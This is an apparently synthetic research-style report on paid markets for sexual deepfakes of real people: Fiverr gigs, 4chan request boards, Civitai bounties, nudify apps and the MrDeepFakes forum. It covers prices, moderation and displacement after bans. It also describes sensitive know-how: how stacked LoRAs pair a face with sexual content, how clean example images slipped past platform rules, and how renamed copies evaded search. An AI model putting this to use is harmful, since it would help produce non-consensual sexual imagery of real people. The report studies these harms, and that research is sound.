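# Markets where people without technical skill pay others to make harmful AI outputs

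## Who buys, who makes and what is sold

A commissioning market is any place where people find others to make work for them to order. Illustrators and programmers have long sold their time in such markets. Generative AI has added harmful outputs to what is sold, above all sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual imagery of real, identifiable people. Buyers often cannot make this imagery themselves, so they pay someone who can, and the seller may need little more than a free model and a good home computer. Researchers have measured the trade in sexual deepfakes fairly carefully. People also hire hackers and buy fraud tools to order, but researchers have measured those trades far less, and conclusions about them rely more on analogy.

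A listing on Fiverr, a large freelance site, shows roughly how an ordinary order works. The seller offers photorealistic images of a person, sexual or otherwise, from $15. The buyer sends a description of the picture and, if the likeness matters, a photograph. Buyers request sexual images by private message. The seller runs the image model Stable Diffusion, perhaps edits the result in Photoshop, and sends back a high-resolution file. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, 2026) reproduces this listing from a sample of 593 sexual ones. The researchers placed no order, so these steps are the seller's own account of the process. The seller does not mention whether the person in the photograph has consented.

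*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a completed sale on a forum that has since shut down. A buyer asked for a deepfake of someone who was allegedly the buyer's partner. The buyer later wrote that the seller made it from just a few photos, took feedback on an early sample, and delivered the work within a week.

The buyer, or requester, wants an output and pays or asks someone else to make it. The seller, or operator, has the skill, models and hardware to produce it. The same roles exist where no one pays. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request edits by posting a photograph with text such as "undress". Those who answer know how to run the models and own the graphics cards, and the regulars call them wizards.

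Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, then change them and run the model at home, where the developer can't see what they do. A hosted model such as Midjourney stays on its developer's servers. People reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor what they do, refuse a request or close an account. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) note in *Deepfakes on Demand* that output filters make deepfakes harder to produce on hosted models but often have little effect when someone runs a model locally. Developers of hosted models still have to use the controls they have. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

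Operators on the 4chan board mostly avoided the issue. Based on an automated detector's estimates of the source model, Cui and colleagues attribute 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model.

People who assess AI risks use the terms uplift, threat model and access restriction. Uplift is how much a system raises a person's chance of causing a harm, or lowers the cost, compared with what that person could do without it. An image model gives a lot of uplift to someone who could never retouch a photograph convincingly, and less to a professional retoucher. Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing people who have the system with people who do not, which gets complicated when the second group can hire someone from the first. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what skill and resources, and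 by what steps. For example, it might describe a teenager who has a phone, six photos of a classmate and twenty dollars, but does not know how to install an image model. An access restriction is any measure that limits who can use a model or what it will do for them, such as a filter that stops a model from undressing people in photos or a decision never to publish the weights.

In a commissioning market, the operator is the person at the keyboard, but the wish to harm a particular person usually comes from the requester. These may therefore not all apply to the operator.

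### Who moves first

Requesters and operators find each other in several ways, and the differences matter both to them and to anyone monitoring the market.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) describes the bounty board on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. A requester publicly posts a description of what they want, with example images and a reward. Operators then compete by submitting entries, and the requester rewards one or more winners. This suits requesters who don't know any operators and couldn't tell a good one from a bad one, because they see the work before choosing. Operators risk doing the work and earning nothing.

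In a request thread or channel, the requester also posts first, but the two sides then negotiate privately. On MrDeepFakes, operators typically replied with a sample of past work and an invitation to message them directly. Buyers and sellers mostly discussed prices in those messages too. Han and colleagues found only 58 posts that named a price the buyer or seller would accept, with sellers asking an average of $87.50 per video. Here the requester has to choose an operator based on reputation and samples, because nobody has made the requested output yet.

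The 4chan board is a free version of this form, and it brings customers to the paid one. Some operators put a Telegram or Discord handle in their username and answer public requests for free, building a portfolio that attracts private commissions, typically for a fee. In 41 days Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and could match an answer to 22.6% of them. The true share is probably higher, because they matched by face recognition, which fails on unclear faces, and could not see anything delivered in private. Even so, a requester who expects to be ignored most of the time has a reason to pay. About three quarters of the requests were for people who were not celebrities, and nobody is likely to have already published a deepfake of them.

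In a gig listing, the operator advertises a fixed-price service before anyone requests it. Requesters order the $15 offer on Fiverr, for example, much as they would order a logo. They never have to say publicly what they want or whom it should depict.

That last point limits what outsiders can learn. A researcher who collects bounties can see demand, including the targets' names, but may miss payments agreed privately. Collecting gigs shows what is for sale, but the researcher has to guess at sales from the number of reviews. Request threads show what people ask for but little about what follows. The forms also overlap in practice. Some 4chan operators open a thread with a menu of three sexual scenes and a set of rules (post one picture, choose one effect, wait your turn), which is effectively a gig listing without a price.

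### A finished output or a reusable tool

Buyers sometimes pay for a picture or video and sometimes for a tool to make more of them. For images, that tool is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that steers an image model towards a particular person, style or act.

The file is small because it stores only a compact correction to the model. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers, and ordinary retraining adjusts all of them. LoRA training leaves a table W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin tables, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, together they contain 16,000, few enough to train on one good graphics card and send as an ordinary download. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a LoRA of a real person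 can take as few as 20 photographs, a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Anyone who has the file can then make as many images of that person as they like.

Requesters distinguish between models and finished images. Of the 4,847 bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 2,984 asked for LoRAs and 1,475 for finished images. Most of the bounties did not involve real people, so these figures show general demand on that board and don't measure the deepfake trade. On Fiverr, about a fifth of the sexual gigs in the sample offered to train a custom model or LoRA.

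A requester who wants images of a celebrity may not need to commission anything. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. In the subset they examined closely, 96% of the variants were of women. For a private person, somebody has to train a LoRA specially, and a requester who can't do that needs an operator.

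A requester who buys the tool has to learn to run it, which takes more work than buying finished pictures, but perhaps not much more. Cui and colleagues found two guides circulating on 4chan that take a reader with no background in machine learning from installing the software to a finished result, and 17 of the 61 most active named operators gave technical advice of their own. Buying the tool can therefore turn a requester into a minor operator.

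Selling a tool such as a LoRA also puts the product beyond the reach of whoever polices the market. A site can delete a bounty or ban a seller, but the buyer still has the file and may share it. Cui and colleagues traced nearly all the sexual models shared on the board to a single archive, where 63% of the models had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them but could still be downloaded. Counting transactions will understate the harm from tools, because the LoRA from one order can be used to make any number of pictures.

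### The self-service alternative

A requester who wants a nude image of someone can use a self-service app or site instead of dealing with an operator. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined twenty such sites in July 2024. They found the sites through campaign groups' lists and "top nudifying apps" articles of the sort a search engine brings up. They went through each site screen by screen, from the landing page to the attempt to delete an account, noting features and prices. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings cover what the sites advertised and charged but not how good the pictures were.

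Using one of the sites takes an upload and a click. Ten required no account until the visitor bought or generated something, and four required no login even then. Twelve accepted a Google account. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, and nine would also place the person in a sexual scene. Half mentioned that the user should have the person's consent, but none checked whether the user had it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article about the same research, reports that results took barely 15 seconds in some cases.

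Across the nineteen automated sites, an image on the cheapest paid tier cost 31 cents on average and ranged from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites offered free undressing, but with a blur or watermark heavy enough to make people pay.

Unlike the others, the twentieth site sold commissions, which makes it the most useful one for this report. Gibson and colleagues call its service human-assisted undressing. The user pays $20, or more for a more explicit picture, and a hired "expert" makes the image with AI tools. This allows a fairly clean price comparison, because the customer gets much the same product as on the other sites at around 65 times the average price. The researchers prefer to compare the sites' prices with the $87.50 charged on MrDeepFakes. That gap is even wider, but the comparison is between a still image and a custom video.

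Self-service has grown since. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), counted 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Its researchers easily found nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores in March 2026, but by June the same search terms no longer brought them up. But in October the Tech Transparency Project, in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 nudify apps. In November Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, described a network of over 400 apps and websites, with apps that look like harmless tools until someone installs them.

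People still pay operators, partly because operators sell something different from the apps. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number of paid deepfake creation services at over 1,700, compared with about 200 nudifier tools. Han and colleagues describe a market split between fast, poor-quality "cheapfakes", which the apps can supply, and custom work at a higher price. Sites offer a fixed set of options, while an operator can take on a longer video, a scene with two people or an awkward camera angle, and will redo the parts that the customer dislikes.

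A requester's ignorance of image models no longer protects the person pictured from the simplest sexual deepfake, a still nude made from one photograph, because software can make it for less than the price of a coffee. More elaborate work still takes skill, but the requester can hire someone who has it, so any protection has to come from the price, the difficulty of finding an operator, or operators' refusals. Outside sexual deepfakes, there may be no cheap sites or willing operators; the figures above can't settle that. People often find it reassuring that most of those who might want to do harm with AI lack the skill, but that may offer little protection if they can hire someone who has it.

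## Civitai's bounty board

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, started in 2022. It raised money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 models and related files published there up to January 2025, and 94% of them were add-ons, meaning LoRAs or similar files that work only in combination with a full model. In the autumn of 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users pay someone to make an add-on or picture they couldn't find. Rival sites such as PixAI and Tensor.Art had no similar feature.

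### How a bounty runs

A requester provides a description, example images and a reward, sets a deadline for entries, and chooses the type of product, such as an image, a video, a LoRA or a complete model. Other users can comment on the request, and a bounty that ends without a winner expires.

The reward is in "buzz", the site's own currency, which costs a dollar per 1,000. According to Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments*, users can buy yellow buzz, tip with it and trade it for services such as bounties, but they can't transfer blue buzz, which they get for signing up or watching adverts.

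Operators can spend their winnings on the site, for example on generating images, but cashing out is harder. Under terms that Civitai (2025) introduced that February, an operator needs a membership and a high enough "creator score", which depends on activity on the site. They can then exchange yellow buzz for a share of a monthly pool of money, so 1,000 buzz, which costs the requester a dollar, may not earn the operator a dollar.

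Within weeks, in November 2023, 404 Media published an early account of the bounties, *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Many of the requests were for models of celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty told 404 Media, "I don't know what measures I could take." The OECD's public database of AI incidents added an entry on the feature that month, *AI Platform Civitai Profits from Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn via Bounty System* (2023), though software wrote the entry and it doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

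Bounties that target private people matter most here, because a ready-made model of the person is unlikely to be available for download. But a reporter who finds one such bounty can't tell how many others there are.

### What people asked for

Ghosh and colleagues collected the public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Their software visited each page twice, because Civitai shows its rating of how explicit an example image is only when blurring is switched on, and the image itself only when blurring is off. The researchers kept the 4,847 bounties for which they had both the images and the ratings.

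Requesters had paid out on 84.1% of these bounties, so someone who posted one could reasonably expect to get something worth rewarding. Another 14.4% had expired, and 1.5% were still running. The payout rate was far higher than the response rate researchers could trace on the free 4chan board, but the comparison is loose because most Civitai bounties did not involve real people.

To identify adult requests, the researchers started with Civitai's own ratings, which run from PG to XXX. They counted a bounty as adult if any of its example images was rated R or above. This definition is broad because R covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity. Under it, 43% of the bounties were adult, and 17% had at least one XXX image. As a check, the researchers ran the images through OpenAI's automated moderation filter. The results matched Civitai's ratings for 77% of bounties, or 84% if R counted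 as safe.

Example images can be tamer than the request, so the researchers also sorted the remaining 2,752 bounties by theme. One person read a sample of 150 and sorted them into eight themes, such as real people, fictional characters and adult material. Two language models then sorted the same sample. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human more than GPT-4o did, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers used it for the rest. They used only one human annotator to limit how many people saw the material, much of which was graphic. That seems a fair reason, but nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

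Including the extra cases that GPT-4.1 found, adult requests made up 48% of all bounties. Fictional characters were the next largest theme at 30%. The adult share was highest among requests for videos (69%) and about half among requests for images and LoRAs. It also rose over time, and by September 2024 adult requests made up more than half of each week's new bounties.

The payments were small. Adult bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, and all the rewards together came to about $27,000 over more than fifteen months. The standard deviation was over $10 in both groups, so a few large rewards pulled the average up and a typical bounty probably paid less. These figures are minimums, because some requesters discussed paying several entrants unofficially, and the researchers could not collect records of those payments.

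It is somewhat surprising that skilled people work for so little. One reason may be that training a LoRA is quick. Operators may also enjoy the contest or want the attention. The data don't show why they do it, but at these prices, lack of money wouldn't have kept many requesters off the board.

### The requests for real people

Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties for images or models of real people, about one in fifteen. Of these, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The other two involved several people or no specific person. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, sex workers, artists and models.

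The true number is probably higher. For bounties with clean example images, GPT-4.1 checked both the text and the pictures and flagged 315 requests. The annotator removed 16 that were not about real people. For bounties with adult images, the researchers sent only the text, because the model rejected very explicit pictures. It flagged 31, and the annotator removed seven. This method would probably have missed a request that included an explicit example and a photograph of a woman but didn't name her. The annotator reviewed only the bounties GPT-4.1 had flagged, so the review could correct false alarms but not find missed requests.

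The researchers are most likely to have missed private people, because they looked up targets' occupations in public sources such as Wikipedia and social media profiles. Four requesters said the target was themselves or their spouse. One of them explained that the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of his request. Nobody could check his claim, and the bounty system gave the woman no way to confirm it.

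Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether a few persistent people were behind most of the demand. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Let n be the number of requesters and xᵢ the number of bounties that requester i posted. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The top line adds up the differences in the number of bounties posted between all pairs of requesters, counting each pair twice. Dividing by the bottom line puts the result on a scale from 0, where everyone posts the same number, to nearly 1, where one person out of many posts them all.

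Suppose three people post 1, 2 and 6 bounties, for a total of nine. The differences between each pair are 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 10, or 20 when each pair counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 9 = 54, so G is 20/54, or about 0.37. If they post 1, 1 and 7 instead, the differences are 0, 6 and 6, and G rises to 24/54, or about 0.44.

Those two cases are close to the real results. The coefficient was 0.37 for adult bounties, 0.41 for safe-for-work ones and 0.45 for requests for real people. The busiest fifth of requesters posted 49%, 53% and 56% of the bounties in those groups, respectively. Requests for real people were slightly more concentrated than the others, but there were only 323 of them. If Civitai had banned the busiest fifth of the people who posted them, 44% of those requests would have remained.

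### When the product is a LoRA

By the researchers' count, 299 of the 323 requests for real people were safe for work and 24 were adult. Some requesters probably did want just a portrait of a favourite actor, but the label describes only the example images they uploaded. GPT-4.1 had instructions to identify real people first and to consider adult content only if there were none. A bounty with clean pictures and a named actress therefore went into the safe group even if the text asked for nudity.

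The product matters even more than the labelling. Most bounties were for LoRAs, though Ghosh and colleagues don't give a separate figure for real people. A LoRA trained entirely on photographs of a fully clothed woman contains her likeness, and whoever runs it decides how to use that likeness. Since each LoRA is a correction added to the same table of numbers, W, a user can load two at once and compute with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, where the first correction supplies the face and the second a sexual act. Neither file has to depict that woman sexually. A clean example picture on the bounty page is therefore almost no evidence of what the buyer later made at home, which the researchers had no way to see.

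Requesters also had a reason to keep their examples clean. Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this applied to the pictures on display. A model that could make sexual images of a real person didn't strictly break the rules as long as the pictures advertising it were clean. Some uploaders were fairly open about this, and one description of a model of an adult performer explained that its training pictures were explicit, so its results would tend to be explicit too.

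The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came mainly from Civitai, where they collected the records of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, and 80% were LoRAs. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* gives a similar number, putting files that copy particular people at about 15% of all the add-ons on the site, or roughly 33,000. About one in seven of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", while only 46 had the tag "nsfw". Some of the people tagged as celebrities were not widely known, and one woman with a model on the site had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

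The bounty board's 323 requests are few compared with the more than 34,000 finished models in this free library. But a winning entry could end up in the library, where thousands of strangers might use a model that one requester paid a few dollars for.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't examine who won the bounties, so nobody has a good description of the operators on this board. The closest evidence is about the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models, who may or may not be the same people. One of them uploaded 975 models. Half uploaded just one each, so the other half were responsible for about 96% of the total. Supply was therefore much more concentrated than demand. Civitai could have shrunk this trade much more by closing the accounts of prolific uploaders than those of prolific requesters.

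Money can't have been the main attraction for most uploaders. Tips on all the "Celebrity" models together came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model. The average bounty paid over a hundred times that per-model figure, but this was still a small sum. At least some people with the skill to make these models will evidently do it for almost nothing. They are hobbyists who make images, though, and people with other dangerous skills may not be willing to work for so little.

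### From a warning notice to a ban

Civitai's lightest measure was a notice that it displayed on some bounties for real people. The notice said that the site allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, even though the bounties offered payment. It also told the person depicted how to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the safe-for-work requests for real people but only 58.3% of the adult ones. Ten of the 24 adult pages lacked it, so the contrast rests on very few cases. Civitai hasn't explained how it decides where the notice goes. If it relies on requesters to declare that a bounty involves a real person, that could explain the gap, since those who want sexual images have the most reason not to declare it.

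Between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai changed its terms to prohibit all bounties for real people. Requests continued, and Ghosh and colleagues still found both adult and safe-for-work ones on the site when they wrote up their results. They don't report how many of the 323 came after the change, so the ban may have reduced the number of requests, and some they saw later may have been old pages that nobody had taken down.

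The 2024 ban also applied only to requests for models of real people. Users could still upload such models, and uploads jumped that same month. Hawkins and colleagues link the jump to the release of Flux, an open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs that gave better results and was cheap to adapt. In December 2024 users added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models. Of the Flux LoRAs the researchers examined from that month, 44% were of real people.

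Pressure from payment companies brought changes that the bounty rule had not. Earlier in 2025, it led Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content, stop users earning money from content depicting real people, and make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and that from 23 May users would be unable to buy buzz or start a membership by card.

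Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. The ban covered even fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's first reason was the law, in particular the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on non-consensual sexual imagery that President Trump had signed that week. Its second was that "specialist payment partners" required the change before they would continue talks. Both reasons may be sincere, but only the second came with a deadline, which was days away. Civitai had hosted these models for two and a half years despite considerable bad press, and it removed them in the week it was losing card payments.

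Pressure from payment processors works on a site that needs ordinary customers to pay by card, but not on an archive that charges nothing. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how the same pressure led Tensor.Art, a Civitai competitor, to "temporarily" restrict pornographic and celebrity models.

### Where the models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to reporters. Hawkins and colleagues had counted only 34,439 a few months earlier, but the library had been growing by thousands a month.

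Many of the deleted models survived. Users had begun to organise on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that changes were coming, and the announcement gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their work. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a large, respectable site for sharing AI models of all kinds. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, and one of the tools they shared could copy models across in batches.

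On Hugging Face the copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress wouldn't find them. The archivists built a separate website to index them. A visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or hash and get a link to the copy. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. Hugging Face could therefore have used a list of the deleted models' hashes to find exact copies on its servers, although a small change to a file would defeat that check. The company didn't reply to 404 Media's questions.

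It is unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and conclude that models of real people probably violate it. 404 Media read the policy some months later and found nothing that explicitly forbade such models.

This is a partial case of displacement, the movement of buyers and sellers to another venue after one closes or restricts them. The reporters tracked existing files, but nobody has shown where requesters went to commission new ones. Freelancers on Fiverr do offer custom LoRAs. The 5,000 copies were only about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. More may have existed elsewhere, and an unknown number must have remained on the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

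The ban probably made things harder for requesters without skill or contacts. Before May 2025 they could search for a name on a site with millions of visitors and download what they found, but afterwards they had to hear about the archive first. 404 Media judged at the time that the ban would hamper the trade significantly, "at least temporarily", which seems about right for famous targets. The ban did less to protect private people, because the operators and the photographs remained.

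### Bounties in late 2026

Civitai responded to the payment problem by turning a filtered view called Civitai Green into a full safe-for-work site with its own "green" buzz, which users could buy by card. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, in April 2026 it made civitai.com the safe-for-work site and moved all adult material to civitai.red.

The bounties are still running. Civitai's weekly change notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), list fixes to the bounty system in October and November 2026. One fixed a bug that let requesters award a bounty to their own entry. Another stops an operator from winning with a file already on someone else's model page. None of the notes from August to November lists a change to the ban on depicting real people. Nobody has repeated Ghosh and colleagues' count, so it isn't known how many requests for depictions of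 real people still get through.

On 20 November 2026 Civitai added a second way to commission work, called Creator Services. A requester browses a list of operators and hires one directly, for example to make a LoRA or a music video. The site holds the buzz in escrow and releases it to the operator 48 hours after the requester accepts the delivery. Civitai plans to add customer reviews. Operators face much less risk of unpaid work than they do with bounties, but requesters can't compare finished entries.

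Users can also train LoRAs on Civitai's own servers, so they no longer need a powerful graphics card, and the company can again supervise the training. In October, though, Civitai stopped checking the captions that users attach to their training pictures. It now checks only the trigger word, which calls up whatever the LoRA has learned. Civitai can't tell from that word alone whether the pictures show a real person, although it may well screen the pictures in other ways. A moderator who sees Harrison Ford's face knows which rule applies, but if the pictures show somebody's classmate, the moderator has to work out that she is a real person and that she never agreed to this.

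## Paid requests on the MrDeepFakes forum

Requesters on MrDeepFakes wanted finished videos, whereas most on Civitai wanted a tool they could run themselves. MrDeepFakes grew out of r/deepfakes, a forum that Reddit banned in 2018, and shut down in May 2025. It combined a video library with a forum. By November 2023, visitors had watched the library's almost 43,000 sexual deepfakes more than 1.5 billion times in total. On the forum, members taught each other to make the videos and requested new ones. A study of both parts by Han and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, is still the fullest account of a paid request market for deepfakes.

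### What the researchers collected

In October and November 2023, Han and colleagues ran software that opened the site's pages in a browser and saved the text. It collected 43,350 posts from 8,198 forum threads, the titles and descriptions of the videos, and about 611,000 public profiles. The researchers opened a free account to see what any member could see. They didn't download pictures or videos, contact anyone or try to identify members.

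The forum's video section held 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. To find out what people were asking for and why, the researchers randomly sampled 263 of the paid requests. Two of them read each request separately and coded it for features such as whether the requester stressed quality or knew the target personally. They based their first codes partly on earlier research on people who abuse intimate images, and added more as new themes emerged. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent for material this messy.

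Public posts show how deals began but seldom show the outcome. About 15% of the sampled requests asked operators to get in touch privately, and only two of the 263 threads closed because someone had fulfilled the request. The researchers also left out discussions in other languages, including those in the forum's Russian and French sections.

### The requesters

Han and colleagues counted 707 requesters in the request section, over 90% of whom had posted only one public request. Some probably went back privately to an operator they liked. Even so, demand was more spread out than on Civitai, and banning repeat customers would have done even less to reduce the trade, at least the part outsiders could see.

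Requests more than tripled after 2021, and 96.2% of the paid ones were for sexual videos. In the sample, only three people asked for a trained model instead of a video, and the forum's section for commissioning models was empty. Seven requesters said they had joined the forum, or posted for the first time, to make their request. Another 31 offered the operator their own material, such as high-resolution films or videos they had taken at a musician's concerts.

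The most obvious of the three motives the researchers found was sexual gratification, which 23.7% of the sampled requests expressed openly. Another was power over the target. One requester wrote that the woman had a huge ego and that the video might humble her, and another offered "bonus points" if the scene looked painful. The evidence for this motive is a handful of posts. Operators replied to all of them, and no moderator objected.

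The third motive, which hadn't appeared in earlier accounts of online abuse, was to give something to the other members. In 7% of requests, the requester presented the commission as a gift to them, for instance because the site had no videos of a certain actress and many people would enjoy one. Some called the operators artists and the result a masterpiece, which may have been flattery aimed at getting a better price. But the idea of a gift fits how the site worked. The median video there had 14,300 views, so when an operator uploaded a commissioned video, thousands of people could watch what one person had paid for. Only 1.9% of requesters specified that they wanted the video for private use.

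The researchers also had codes for revenge, bullying, sexual extortion and damage to someone's reputation, but never used them. This is weak evidence that no requesters had these motives, because most requests gave no motive and a person planning blackmail has no reason to tell a public forum.

### People who weren't celebrities

The forum allowed requests only for celebrities, and requesters had to name them. The site defined a celebrity as someone with, among other things, at least 100,000 followers on Instagram or 200,000 on TikTok. In the sample, 11% of requests didn't identify the target. Eight of those said outright that the person wasn't a celebrity, and two described people from the requester's own life, a girl he "liked" and a partner. Verified operators offered to fill both requests, and the video of the partner is the completed sale described earlier.

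Moderators didn't remove either request. When another member asked for a deepfake of himself and offered to prove his consent, a moderator replied that some creators would want verification before they started, which implies that others wouldn't. One request appeared to seek sexual imagery involving two boys. It got no public reply, but moderators didn't remove it or issue a warning.

The video site had the same rule and enforced it just as loosely. Han and colleagues used news stories, search engines and social media to look up the 1,942 people who appeared most often. They found that 271, or 14%, fell far short of the site's definition of a celebrity, and they could find no online presence for 29. Two uploaders had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of them little known outside Guatemala. Some targets may have deleted their accounts because of the deepfakes, which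 would make the count too high. But the researchers checked only the more frequently depicted half of the targets, and private people are more likely to be in the other half.

The count of private targets, a few out of 263, may be too low. It includes only people named or hinted at by requesters who were willing to break a posted rule in public, and more cautious requesters could have messaged an operator instead.

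### Why anyone trusted the operators

About 228 members had replied to paid or free requests. They replied to eight requests each on average, but 10 to 15 of them replied to far more, and one replied to 531, over two fifths of all the requests on the forum. Many of these replies were stock phrases telling the requester to check their private messages.

On the forum, 94.7% of paid requests got a reply, compared with 72.9% of unpaid requests. The median wait was 16 hours for paid requests and five days for unpaid ones. Offering money clearly got attention, but a reply was often just an advert. One advertiser who replied to many requests could raise the reply rate considerably without making any videos.

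Free requests on other sites are fulfilled much less often, though researchers measure this differently. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) examined 813 threads from 4chan's "/b/" board in the second half of 2025. They found that 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) got a reply that shared something. They counted only replies that linked back to the request, so they would have missed images posted without a link. That may partly explain why their rate is so far below the one Cui and colleagues got by matching faces, but in both studies most people who asked for free images got nothing that the researchers could find.

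A requester on MrDeepFakes could hardly sue an operator who took the money and disappeared or did poor work, but the forum gave strangers several reasons to trust each other.

The forum's most formal credential was a badge for "verified" video creators. Applicants had to show that they had the image collections or software the work required, describe how they made their videos, and link to at least three videos that moderators hadn't removed. Their account had to be at least 30 days old and free of warnings. By late 2023, 488 people had the badge, about a quarter of everyone who had uploaded a video, and 55 of them had replied to paid requests. Verified creators could sell downloads and advertise on the forum, and their uploads skipped a moderation queue that could take several days.

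The badge showed that an operator could make deepfakes and had stayed on good terms with the moderators. It didn't show whether the operator asked for consent, and the operators who offered to depict private people also had the badge.

Operators also used their free videos as adverts. Nearly a fifth of their replies in paid threads linked to videos they had posted on the site, and about a quarter of the video descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages. Operators also seem to have had some of these videos removed. Almost 2,000 video pages no longer worked when the researchers visited, and three quarters of the deleted ones carried a note that the creator had asked for the removal.

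The forum also had a thread for customer reviews, and some operators sent an early sample for comment. Twelve of the sampled requesters asked to see a portfolio, and two wanted a verified or well-reviewed operator. The rest may have checked without saying so, since anyone could look up an operator's badge and videos.

Any forum can give out badges and host reviews, and legitimate freelance sites do much the same. But a record of badges and reviews takes time to build up, and it depends on operators keeping the same name from one job to the next.

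### What a video cost

Han and colleagues searched the 2,863 posts in the paid threads for currency symbols and found 184 posts about costs. The average of $87.50 mentioned earlier comes from the 58 posts that remained after they removed spam and other irrelevant posts. About 35% of the quoted prices were at least $100, and 12% were at least $200.

Prices ranged from $1 to $1,500, but neither end is a good guide to what people paid. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video, ready in half an hour, and it excluded oral sex, which is hard to fake because something covers part of the face. The $1,500 was a moderator's estimate of what a film-effects professional might charge for a scene the moderator considered impossible with AI. Nobody is known to have paid it. Han and colleagues don't make clear whether their mean includes that figure. If it does, removing it would lower the mean to about $63.

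Longer videos cost somewhat more, but the correlation between length and price was only 0.29, so a linear relationship with length accounts for about 8% of the variation in price. Requesters offered more for difficult camera angles and for several targets in one video. They also offered more for male targets, because members had collected fewer pictures of men.

Moderators warned requesters against offers of $10 to $50, saying good work wasn't possible at those prices. One of these moderators also sold deepfakes, so the advice was partly a warning against cheaper competitors. But members reported similar quality problems with the fast automated tools of the time.

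Operators' earnings are hard to determine. The researchers found 292 Bitcoin addresses on video pages, and about 20% of them had received at least $1,000 since their owners joined the site, but the payments could have been for anything. Operators also sold downloads for $2 to $32 each and linked to their pages on subscription sites. A senior member complained that AI had made it harder to earn money from fakes because so many more people could make them, but noted that it had also created a trade in fakes of people who weren't famous.

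### Why people paid when the software was free

Requesters could have learned to make the videos themselves instead of paying someone. The two programs that members used most, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, were free, and the forum had guides to them. Members were friendly to beginners, and four out of five question threads got an answer, with a median wait of 3.4 hours.

Operators had three things that newcomers lacked, and the first was a collection of pictures. The programs had to be trained on thousands of images of a face from many angles and with many expressions, which somebody had to collect and clean. Members freely shared collections for famous people, asking for payment in only two of the 711 threads offering them. But they posted a link to files in only 8% of the 326 threads requesting a new collection. Fans of a well-known actress could find this work, the hardest part of the job,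 already done, but anyone interested in an obscure person would need to do it or pay for it.

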